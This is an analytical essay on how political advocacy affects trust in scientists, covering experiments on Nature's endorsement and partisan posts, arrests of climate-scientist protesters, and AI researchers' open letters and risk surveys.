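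Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed (by 0.85 standard deviations) and unbiased (by 0.63). These are very large effects for a short message. Biden supporters became slightly more confident that the journal was well informed (by 0.11), and their views on its bias did not clearly change.

Zhang also measured whether the endorsement affected where participants looked for information about the virus. While the Delta variant was spreading, the survey offered them articles from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites about how well vaccines worked against new variants. Trump supporters who had read about the new design asked for *Nature*'s article 37 percent of the time. Among those who had read about the endorsement, the rate was 14 percentage points lower. Biden supporters' requests did not differ significantly between the two groups.

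The endorsement also reduced trust in other scientists, though by much less. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists' knowledge fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their trust in those scientists' impartiality fell by 0.16. Each drop is about a sixth of the existing gap between Trump and Biden supporters. This one endorsement could therefore plausibly have widened the partisan gap in trust, but it would account for only a small part of it. Reading about the endorsement did not measurably change opinions of Biden or Trump, so it seems to have reduced trust while doing almost nothing to win votes.

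The experiment shows how people react when they learn about the endorsement, but not how many voters heard of it. Zhang surveyed people only once, so the experiment can't show how long the distrust lasted. It also doesn't show whether *Nature* could have kept more of its readers' trust by making the same criticisms of Trump without endorsing his opponent. The answer would be especially useful for understanding groups like the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose 2004 statement criticized an administration but endorsed nobody.

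### Political posts by individual scientists

Individual scientists, like *Nature*, lose public trust when they sound partisan. In *Politicized Scientists* (2024), Alabrese, Capozza and Garg first measured how often academics take political sides. Between 2016 and 2022, 44 percent of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter took a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7 percent of other American users.

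They then showed 1,700 Americans invented academic profiles, with political leanings based on real tweets, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people. Politically neutral scientists came out as the most credible. The penalties, compared with a neutral scientist, were:

| Scientist's apparent politics | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
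| Strong Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderate Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderate Democrat | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strong Democrat | 11% | 10.7% |

Democrats and Republicans again responded differently, which the averages do not show. Democrats rated Democratic-leaning scientists about the same as neutral ones and trusted Republican-leaning scientists less. Republicans generally favored moderately Republican scientists but lost some confidence in the most conservative ones, though less than in Democratic scientists. Strongly Republican scientists therefore lost trust among both parties, which helps explain why their penalty was so large. Their posts may also have struck readers as more extreme than those of strongly Democratic scientists.

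A smaller test with 135 journalists from several countries had a similar result. They rated Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones and were 40 percent less likely to include the Republicans' opinion pieces in a newsletter. The differences between Democratic and neutral scientists were too small to distinguish from zero, probably because many of the journalists were liberal.

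Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists and found that they expected a larger penalty, even for partisan posts, than the experiments had shown.

### Why the results differ

Scientists seem to lose much more trust by supporting a party than by supporting a policy. Donner places scientists' statements on a continuum from reporting findings, through recommending an action, to urging people to use a political tactic such as voting or protesting. Zhang uses this continuum to reconcile the *Nature* results with Kotcher's, since Wilson recommended policies while *Nature* told people how to vote. Motta's finding that conservatives felt colder toward scientists after the March for Science also fits this pattern.

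The continuum doesn't explain why recommending compulsory flu shots hurt Wilson and recommending limits on coastal building helped him, because both recommendations were for laws. The difference may depend on what a reader learns from each recommendation about whether he is impartial. Suppose a reader believes a source is impartial with probability *q*. An impartial source would make a certain statement with probability *a*, and a biased one with probability *b*. After hearing the statement, the reader should revise *q* to *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

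A Trump supporter might start out 80 percent sure that *Nature* is impartial. He thinks an impartial journal would have had a 10 percent chance of endorsing Biden, and a biased one a 50 percent chance. After hearing about the endorsement, he should be only 44 percent sure that it is impartial. A Biden supporter who also starts at 80 percent may think an impartial journal was just as likely as a biased one to endorse Biden, so she has no reason to change her mind. Both are being rational, but they disagree about what an honest expert would say.

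On this account, signs about hand washing are harmless because almost everyone expects an honest doctor to favor them, but compulsory shots are riskier because many people don't expect an honest doctor to favor those. If the account is right, people who already knew about *Nature*'s endorsement should react less, and Zhang found that they did. Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. But those who were sure also lost some trust, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Being reminded of politics may also lower trust.

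A scientists' organization that never endorses a candidate may still seem partisan if the parties have already divided over its subject. Alabrese and colleagues also compared economists who shared research on politically charged subjects with economists who openly signaled a political leaning. Republicans gave lower ratings to economists who merely shared research that seemed to favor the other side. The invented profiles drew on tweets from political debates, including those on climate action, where a scientist can sound like a Democrat just by asking for a policy.

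It is less clear how much the loss of trust depends on whether the speaker is one scientist or an institution. Wilson's post about nuclear plants lowered trust only in Wilson, while *Nature*'s endorsement also lowered trust in scientists in general. Zhang suggests that people may see a famous journal as representing the whole scientific community. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this, including that Wilson recommended policies while *Nature* endorsed a candidate. Most of the organizations in the nuclear and climate campaigns were institutions that recommended policies, a combination neither experiment tested.

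### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments showed each participant a single message. A real organization may speak every week for decades, and the effects could accumulate or people could get used to the messages. Van Sebille and colleagues speculate that steady advocacy by climate scientists might even raise their credibility over the long run.

Most of the speakers were invented, so readers had no earlier opinion of them. Dr. Wilson also fit the stereotype of a scientist. The Kotcher team portrayed him as an older white man and thought that women and nonwhite scientists might have less freedom to advocate. Alabrese and colleagues found no significant effect of a scientist's gender on credibility, which slightly eases the concern about women.

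Most of the studies also measured what people said about trust, not what they did. Two exceptions are Zhang's article requests and a test by Alabrese and colleagues in which people could sign up for a newsletter. There too, people were more willing to sign up when a scientist's politics matched their own. These results suggest that stated distrust has some practical consequences. A full test would require following people long enough to see whether they vaccinated their children or voted differently.

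The experiments also showed readers no opponent's reply to Wilson's proposal, whereas Robert Jastrow publicly attacked the Union of Concerned Scientists' numbers on missile defense. If most of the damage to trust comes from the attacks that advocacy provokes, these experiments would not have measured it.

Kotcher's study didn't test forceful methods such as rallies and civil disobedience. A later study, described in *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024), found that joining climate protests did not undermine researchers' academic credibility, at least among students.

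None of these experiments put a scientists' organization inside a coalition. A direct test would show people the same report on reactor safety under the name of a scientists' organization, an activist group, or both. Researchers could then check whether adding the scientists' name makes the report more believable to readers who distrust the activists, and how much trust in the scientists those readers lose, if any.

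## What followed when climate scientists broke the law in protest?

Since about 2019, a growing number of climate scientists have turned to civil disobedience, meaning deliberate, public, nonviolent lawbreaking as protest. Most experiments on scientists' advocacy have tested lawful messages such as op-eds. In one experiment, readers trusted a scientist arrested for protesting fairly well, but less than one who only taught and did research. Another large study found that a scientist's presence at a protest did not increase public support for the protesters' cause.

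### A rule about reports

The IPCC sets the best-known standard of restraint in the field. Under its governing principles, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy." The IPCC (2010) describes the goal as information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive." According to PBMC's *Policy directed by science*, the people who write the IPCC's volumes on cutting emissions like to compare themselves to mapmakers. In its 2018 report, for example, the IPCC could describe what it would take to limit warming to 1.5°C, but not tell governments to choose that limit.

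The rule protects an unusual arrangement with governments. *Policy relevance and neutrality* quotes the IPCC as saying that governments, by endorsing its reports, "acknowledge the authority of their scientific content." A government would be less willing to do this if it expected the IPCC to tell it to close its coal mines.

The neutrality rule covers reports, not what their authors do in their own time. Authors have other rules to follow, since the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* also mentions a conflict of interest policy, but many evidently feel free to campaign. *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action*, by Capstick, Thierry and colleagues, reports that around two-fifths of IPCC authors have signed petitions or letters calling for action, and that a quarter say they have joined protests. An author who blocks a road can still make the next report look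 less neutral to people who dislike the protest, even without breaking the neutrality rule.

### From petitions to arrests

In an early case, James Hansen was directing NASA's Goddard Institute when police arrested him in 2009 at a protest against mountaintop-removal coal mining in West Virginia, and again in 2011 at a protest outside the White House against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. He kept the job until he retired in 2013.

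In October 2019, according to New Internationalist, more than 1,500 scientists signed a declaration supporting nonviolent direct action on climate change. Small groups of them began joining protests by Extinction Rebellion, a movement that uses mass civil disobedience. Scientist Rebellion, an international collective of scientists, started in 2020. *Environmental transition* (2023) lists its demands as emergency cuts in carbon emissions and "degrowth," a planned reduction in production and consumption, supported by a redistribution of wealth. The demand for emissions cuts follows fairly directly from climate science if one accepts the goal of limiting warming. Degrowth and redistribution are much more political, and a climate scientist has no special authority on them.

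In April 2022, around 1,000 scientists demonstrated in more than 25 countries. Environment Africa Magazine reports that police arrested several who had blocked traffic or locked themselves to bank entrances and the White House. The 1,000 figure covers everyone who demonstrated, so it doesn't show how many broke the law.

Peter Kalmus, a climate scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, chained himself to a JPMorgan Chase building in Los Angeles. Rose Abramoff, a climate scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, chained herself to the White House fence. Two days later, she and other activists marched down a Washington highway at rush hour, and police arrested her again. She told E&E News (*Scientists risk arrest to demand climate action*) that she had never tried civil disobedience before and that she was acting on her own behalf, not her laboratory's.

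### The dismissal at Oak Ridge

Abramoff still had her job eight months after those arrests, but she lost it over a protest at the December 2022 meeting of the American Geophysical Union (AGU). She and Kalmus went on stage with a banner to urge their colleagues to leave the lab for the streets, and the AGU removed both of them from the meeting.

*Scientists under arrest* (Grossman, 2024), a *Nature* feature that Heins reposted, describes how the scientists' employers responded. Oak Ridge fired Abramoff, accusing her of "misuse of government resources" and of violating its code of business ethics and conduct. She replied that she had protested on stage in her free time, after finishing her government work at the conference. Kalmus got a warning from his laboratory and kept his job.

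The laboratory's stated grounds for dismissing Abramoff concerned its resources and rules, not civil disobedience. Her reply addresses her working time, but if the laboratory paid for the trip, it could still argue that she used its money to reach the stage. Even so, dismissal seems harsh for a brief interruption, especially when another government-funded laboratory only issued a warning. A year later, the AGU maintained that it had been right to remove the protesters, but its 2023 meeting included four official sessions on climate activism and grief. By then Abramoff was working as an independent researcher in Maine.

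The legal risks have also grown in some places. In 2023 the British Parliament created a specific offense in England and Wales, which can lead to prison, for "locking on," or attaching oneself to a building or another person to cause disruption. Even so, scientists do not seem to have stopped breaking the law in protest. In February 2026, Finnerty (2026) described a growing number of scientists as taking part in activism, including civil disobedience.

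A few well-known cases can't show how often an arrest damages a scientist's career. That would take a list of arrested scientists, including those who never made the news, and a record of how courts and employers treated each one.

### The case for lawbreaking

Capstick and colleagues published their argument in August 2022. All six had taken part in groups carrying out civil disobedience, which they disclosed.

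Supporters of civil disobedience by climate scientists argue that other methods have failed. Scientists have warned governments for decades, but emissions have kept growing and powerful interests have obstructed cuts. Supporters think a scientist who risks arrest now communicates urgency better than another paper can, because people see particular meaning in an act of personal sacrifice. They accept breaking the law only in response to an unjust threat to people's rights to life and well-being, and only after protesters have tried other means. The action must also have some chance of working and avoid harm. Protesters should accept the risk of arrest and oppose particular policies without rejecting the legitimacy of the state.

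Supporters of lawbreaking by scientists have some evidence that civil disobedience works. An analysis of campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world found that civil disobedience improved the chances of success beyond what other tactics achieved. But people who obstruct a pipeline can delay it and raise its cost whatever the public thinks of them, while scientists who paste their papers to a government building have to persuade somebody. The analysis also covers protests in general, so it doesn't show that scientists make them more effective. And the failure of quiet advice is not evidence that lawbreaking will succeed, since a government can ignore both.

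### Büntgen's objection and the replies

Ulf Büntgen, a geography professor at Cambridge, took the opposite view in a 2024 comment in *npj Climate Action*. Ocean Oculus' *Should scientists be activists?* quotes him as writing that scholars "should not have a priori interests in the outcome of their studies." Varsity reports that he also worried that activists who "pretend to be scientists" could damage the credibility of the whole field. He recommended separating climate science from climate activism "conceptually and practically," according to an extract in Hot Air's *The importance of distinguishing climate science from climate activism* (2024).

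Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024), in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, called this "fundamentally flawed." They argued that activism does not inherently bias research and that value-free science is neither possible nor desirable, much as Douglas had argued. They said scientists should instead work out which influences of values are acceptable. Anguelovski and colleagues (2025), in *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism*, added that Büntgen had not defined "science" or "activism." That complaint is fair, because writing to a newspaper and blocking a railroad raise different problems.

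Gavin Schmidt, Hansen's successor at the Goddard Institute, argued in a RealClimate post about the exchange that people who dislike what a scientist advocates often attack the scientist for advocating anything, which saves them from defending their own values. That surely happens, but it does not describe Büntgen well. He wrote that the world's continuing failure to reduce emissions motivated him.

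Büntgen's worry about bias seems to treat two kinds of interest as one. A scientist who wants emissions cut has an interest in a policy, but also has good reason to hope that warming will turn out slower than expected. A scientist who has gone to jail over a climate emergency, however, might find a reassuring result embarrassing to publish. It would help to compare what activist scientists and their colleagues have published on the same questions and check whether the activists' errors lean toward alarm, because general arguments about neutrality can't settle whether activism biases research.

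### What climate scientists think

Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, report interviews with 47 climate experts, 27 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Six worked mainly on communicating climate science, and the rest were natural scientists. The interviews took place from April to August 2018, before the large protests, so they are better evidence about advocacy in general than about arrests.

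The interviewees' main worries about advocacy were that it could bias research or make it look biased, and that scientists could abuse their authority by speaking on subjects outside their expertise. Their main reasons for advocacy were to defend science against misuse and to warn the public of harm. The same person could hold several of these views. Some thought that even staying silent meant taking a side, and one said that people had accused him of opposing climate action because he did not speak up for it.

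Many of the interviewees' fears were about colleagues rather than the public. Interviewees thought losing other scientists' support could hurt their research and careers. Many of the younger ones wanted to do more advocacy but worried about the risk, and some planned to wait until they had better reputations. If this is common, younger scientists may be less free than older ones to protest about climate change, even though they will live with it for longer.

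Interviewees also described a mistake that bears on the claim that quiet advice has failed. A scientist presents findings to officials without recommending anything, but thinks the findings obviously call for a new policy. When no policy follows, the scientist concludes that the officials did not understand and explains the findings again. But the officials may have understood and weighed the policy's drawbacks differently. Capstick and colleagues could answer that many officials act in bad faith, which is sometimes true, but inaction alone doesn't prove it.

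Messling and colleagues recruited people partly through other participants, so their study shows which reasons scientists give, but not how common each one is. Surveys are better for measuring how common they are. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) summarizes a 2024 global survey that Dablander led. More scientists agreed than disagreed that scientists should do more advocacy and protest, about a quarter reported having protested, and almost half said they were willing to engage in civil disobedience.

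The last figure is probably too high for scientists as a whole, because those who care about climate change are more likely to answer a survey about it. If only a quarter of all scientists were willing, but they were three times as likely as the others to respond, half of the answers would come from willing scientists. Self-selection can be severe. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes another international survey in which roughly half of the climate scientists who took part already belonged to an activist group. Saying yes in a survey is also much easier than blocking a road, so fewer scientists may act than say they would.

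### How much trust does an arrested scientist lose?

The first experiment on how people respond to a climate scientist's arrest was encouraging for protesters. As Reynolds describes it, 303 students at a New York university read an article about how weaker winds could make heat waves more dangerous. Students who learned that police had arrested its author during a protest against fossil fuel companies saw a greater risk to human life than those who read that he had raised money for climate causes or only urged people to act. They found his research just as credible as the other students did. But in every version the scientist campaigned in some way, so the experiment could not show how an arrested scientist compares with one who stays out of politics.

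Thürmer and colleagues added that comparison in September 2025. They showed 636 Americans short descriptions of two environmental scientists. Police had arrested one of them for trying to block trains carrying plastic goods or natural gas to a port, while the other taught classes, organized lectures and answered questions. The average ratings were:

| What readers rated | Teacher and researcher | Arrested scientist |
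|---|---|---|
| The scientist's expertise (1–7) | 6.24 | 5.42 |
| The scientist's integrity (1–7) | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Trust in the scientist's findings (0–10) | 8.15 | 6.71 |
| Trust in other scientists on the same subject (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.13 |
| The reader's own intention to act (0–10) | 6.99 | 6.31 |

The losses in the first three rows are about half a standard deviation or slightly more, and those in the last two are about a quarter. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians was rated only 0.15 standard deviations less competent than one who gave public lectures and interviews.

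Some of the measured damage from the arrest may come from how the team worded the descriptions. The teacher "provides evidence-based information" and answers questions openly, while the protester urges "drastic action." Readers may have rated the teacher higher for good teaching as well as rating the protester lower for breaking the law. Each reader also saw both scientists, which makes the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a newspaper. The direction of the result is believable, but the true damage could well be smaller than measured.

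The protesting scientist's ratings fell less among people on the left and people with high trust in science. Trust in the scientist's findings fell by 1.81 points on the ten-point scale among readers who did not call themselves activists, compared with 0.78 among those who did.

### Trust in other scientists, and support for the policy

In October 2024, Dablander and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,856 Americans to test the effect of a scientist's involvement in a protest. Participants read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling, either a legal march or a blockade that led to arrests. In some versions only ordinary citizens took part, while in others an environmental scientist named Alex Fraser endorsed or joined the protest.

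Fraser's involvement had no detectable effect on trust in environmental scientists in general, whereas Thürmer and colleagues found a small loss. This may be because the two studies asked different questions. Thürmer's team asked about scientists working on the same narrow subject as the person described, right after participants had read about that person's arrest. The question from Dablander's team covered all environmental scientists and followed an article in which Fraser was easy to miss. Only 29 percent of participants mentioned a scientist's involvement when summarizing the versions that included him.

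The study by Dablander and colleagues also provides little evidence about Fraser's own credibility. Participants trusted him about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it, but the researchers did not test a version in which he did neither. Anyone who cites the study to show that scientists can break the law without losing credibility is relying on a comparison between joining a protest and endorsing one.

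The study is more informative about policy. Support for expanding offshore drilling was about the same whether Fraser joined the protest, endorsed it or did not appear. The data were about 44 times as likely if scientists had no effect as if they had the predicted effect. Participants also chose how much of a possible $100 prize to give to environmental groups, and Fraser's involvement did not change those donations. A blockade reduced support for the activists compared with a legal march, but it did not clearly change opinions on drilling.

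Climate protests may still do some good. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, found that the share of Germans worried about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points in the two weeks after a protest. The study covered climate protests in general, not protests by scientists. Studies of disruptive tactics disagree. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (2026) lists some that found less support for climate policies afterward and others that found no harm or more concern.

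Like most of the experiments on lawful advocacy, these three recorded only immediate reactions to an invented scientist. The protesters in 2022 were trying to influence governments and banks, partly through news coverage, and the experiments could not measure whether they succeeded. Nor do the results show how a minister reacts when a well-known adviser goes to jail.

Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists who want to protest could do so as private citizens. Messling's interviewees doubted that this would work because, in their experience, audiences kept treating them as experts even after they said they were speaking as citizens. Protesting as private citizens would also weaken Capstick's argument, which depends on the public knowing that those arrested are scientists.

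## What have AI researchers' signed statements asked for, and how do they compare?

AI researchers have mostly warned the public by signing statements. Signing takes a minute and is much less risky than getting arrested, so it is weaker evidence of conviction. A long list of names can still show that people who understand the technology are worried about it, but how much worry it shows depends on the exact wording of the statement.

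### From a pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that the letter did not affect the industry's pace.

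In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, and the heads of rival AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

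On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier," asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In September, more than 20 researchers published a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research rapidly improve their successors. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Researchers can explain their reasoning more fully in a paper than in a petition, so readers can dispute particular steps.

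The following month, scientists published a letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signers from 34 countries, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI.

| Statement | Organizer | Text or demand | Who signed, and how many | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Researchers and technology figures, including Elon Musk; more than 30,000 | Publicity and debate, but no slowdown |
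| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Academics and heads of rival AI companies; hundreds | The UN secretary-general cited it when proposing global governance of AI |
| Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | A coalition of nonprofits | Binding international limits on AI by the end of 2026 | Scientists, former heads of state and others; over 200 | Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did not join |
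| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Scientists, politicians, religious leaders, celebrities and the public; about 134,000 | Wide coverage, but no prohibition |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for tools to pace AI development | Employees and executives; about 1,300 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
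| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Its authors | An analysis of automated AI research | Researchers; more than 20 | Press coverage |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | AI and cybersecurity scientists | Keep cyber-capable models offline by default; create an international body and a registry of failures | Scientists; 499 | The EU's technology chief said existing law was sufficient |

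### Why vague sentences gather more names

In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety wrote that its 2023 sentence about extinction was meant to establish a consensus about the risks, while the pause letter had called for a specific policy on a clear schedule. A company head could sign the sentence without changing anything about the business. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, notes that Musk had backed the pause letter, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had backed the extinction sentence, but none of the three joined the call for binding rules. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, did join that call.

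Signing can be even harder when a demand directly affects the signers' employers. In June 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a letter asking AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks. Six of them stayed anonymous.

"Pacing the Frontier" got about a hundred times as many signers, partly because of careful wording. The blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the drafters asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, wrote "pace" instead of "pause," and did not spell out the worst things that might happen. OpenAI also helped shape the language, according to Altman, quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

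The wording was acceptable to people who want quite different things. One OpenAI signer, Micah Carroll, wrote that the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development." Another, who posts as viemccoy, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping." The number of signers therefore measures how many employees accept the mildest reading of the text.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the race to superintelligence, called the letter "softpedaling." He suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while many signers are thinking of machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks it was the right choice. It may have been, if the main aim was to get competing companies to endorse the same request, but a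 warning is less useful to the public if it understates how frightened its signers are.

Vague wording also leaves more for journalists to interpret. Notebookcheck's headline *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the request for tools as a request for a slowdown, although the article itself describes it correctly.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence is stronger, but its signers also interpret it differently. It calls for a "prohibition." Russell, who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." The two conditions for lifting the prohibition probably helped persuade him and others to sign. When organizers of a different one-sentence statement asked alignment researchers to support a ban, some refused even though they agreed with its main point. Some objected that it did not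 say how a ban would end, others that a term was ambiguous or that it left out their main concern. One way to avoid such refusals is to ask the people whose names matter most, before drafting a statement, what they would sign.

The policy analyst Dean Ball criticized the 2025 statement for not explaining how anyone could carry out a moratorium. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out such details. By July 2026 Ball was working for OpenAI, and he signed "Pacing the Frontier," writing that the world needs a plan for slowing down. His new job may have influenced him, but his position was fairly consistent, because the 2026 letter asked for the practical work he had said was missing.

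A specific demand can still unite employees of rival companies when it protects all of them. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter urging limits on military uses of AI. Its signers feared that the government would pressure each company by suggesting that the others were about to give in, so each company stood to gain if employees of both refused together. The October 2026 letter was also specific, and hundreds of scientists signed it, many of whom would not have to pay for the safeguards it demanded.

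### Who did not sign

Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reprints, estimated that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the evening it came out. These estimates are rough because he took the numbers of employees from LinkedIn. A low percentage is weak evidence of disagreement, since some employees may not have seen the letter or may not work on AI research.

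*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list, in which 267 of the first 1,134 signers are anonymous. Nearly a quarter hid their names, which is odd given that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed openly. They may have worked for less sympathetic managers or wanted to avoid abuse online. The public has to take the organizers' word that these people exist and work where they say they do.

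### What celebrities and politicians add

The signers of the 2025 statement included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signers early on, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. The Future of Life Institute later reported 134,015 signers, more than ten times as many as signed Pauling's petition against nuclear tests.

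Such a total is very weak evidence of what AI researchers think. The institute checks e-mail addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names it publishes. These checks help confirm that signers are real, but not that they know anything about AI. The Union of Concerned Scientists had a similar problem when it cited its membership, since most members were not physical scientists.

Celebrities have a legitimate place on this statement because one of its conditions is public support, and a prince is as entitled as anyone to say that he does not want superintelligence. The other condition is scientific consensus, and his signature is not evidence of that. The institute would make the distinction clearer if it reported separate totals for AI researchers, other scientists and everyone else.

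Politicians bring a different risk, since people who dislike a party may come to distrust a cause its members support. Having signers from both parties should reduce this risk. AI also seems less partisan than climate change so far. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll that found concern in both parties about the speed of AI development, and few people who thought either party handled AI better.

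The institute has also built a coalition of organizations. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America among its supporters. These groups can reach people who have never heard of Bengio. Their support shows how politically broad the coalition is, but it doesn't affect whether the scientists are right.

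### How far do the experts agree?

The best evidence about expert opinion comes from surveys, because their organizers choose whom to ask. The largest is by AI Impacts, a research group that first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Just over half put the chance at 10 percent or more.

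*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the previous survey, in 2023, had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The median then doubled, while the mean rose by only about two points. Because people tend to choose round numbers, the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a fairly small share of them change their answers.

Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited responded. If 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, but only 20 percent of the others would have, the figure for everyone invited would be about 23 percent (0.1 × 51 + 0.9 × 20). Nobody knows whether the people who didn't respond are less worried. The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less.

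Campaigners sometimes simplify the result. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI, who described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all." But the question also covered futures in which people survive but lose control, so the median estimate for extinction alone is probably lower. Scher's version is easier to remember and more alarming than the original, as was the climate campaigners' "12 years."

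Other surveys are smaller or ask about something else:

- In a study of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is far less than extinction.
- Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers. Almost two-thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, but nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.
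- A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it low, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

AI researchers clearly agree less about AI's risks than National Academy members did about missile defense in the 1980s, when nearly four-fifths of those polled strongly doubted it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that well-known AI figures' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (Roman Yampolskiy). Different definitions of catastrophe explain some of that range, but they can hardly explain a ten-thousandfold difference.

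*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments that LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yampolskiy and others made in podcast interviews. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, so that no one keeps a decisive lead, and expects personal AI assistants to block attacks by other AI systems, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that humanity would get no second chance after a failure, and that keeping a self-modifying system safe forever would require software with no bugs.

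The two men agree on the current state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Pauling and Teller were in a similar position over fallout, but biologists could study small doses of radiation, while nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence.

The surveys support the claim that many AI researchers consider the risk too large to ignore and that LeCun's estimate is unusually low. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further than the surveys support when he said in 2023 that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on par with nuclear war. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he treated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk as the view of all experts.

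### Do the signers profit from what they warn about?

Many of the people who sign statements about AI own shares in AI companies or earn large salaries from them, which is unusual among scientists who have warned the public. The atomic scientists of 1945 worked in the laboratories that Congress was about to regulate but did not own them, and Pauling had no financial stake in the nuclear tests whose fallout he warned about.

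One common accusation is that the warnings are advertising, because saying a product might destroy the world implies that it is very powerful. Another is that they help large companies get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, wrote in 2023 of "self-interested opportunists" whose companies would become a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors." LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger. He has also called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AI while building it, though LeCun still worked for Meta at the time and so had an interest in the argument too.

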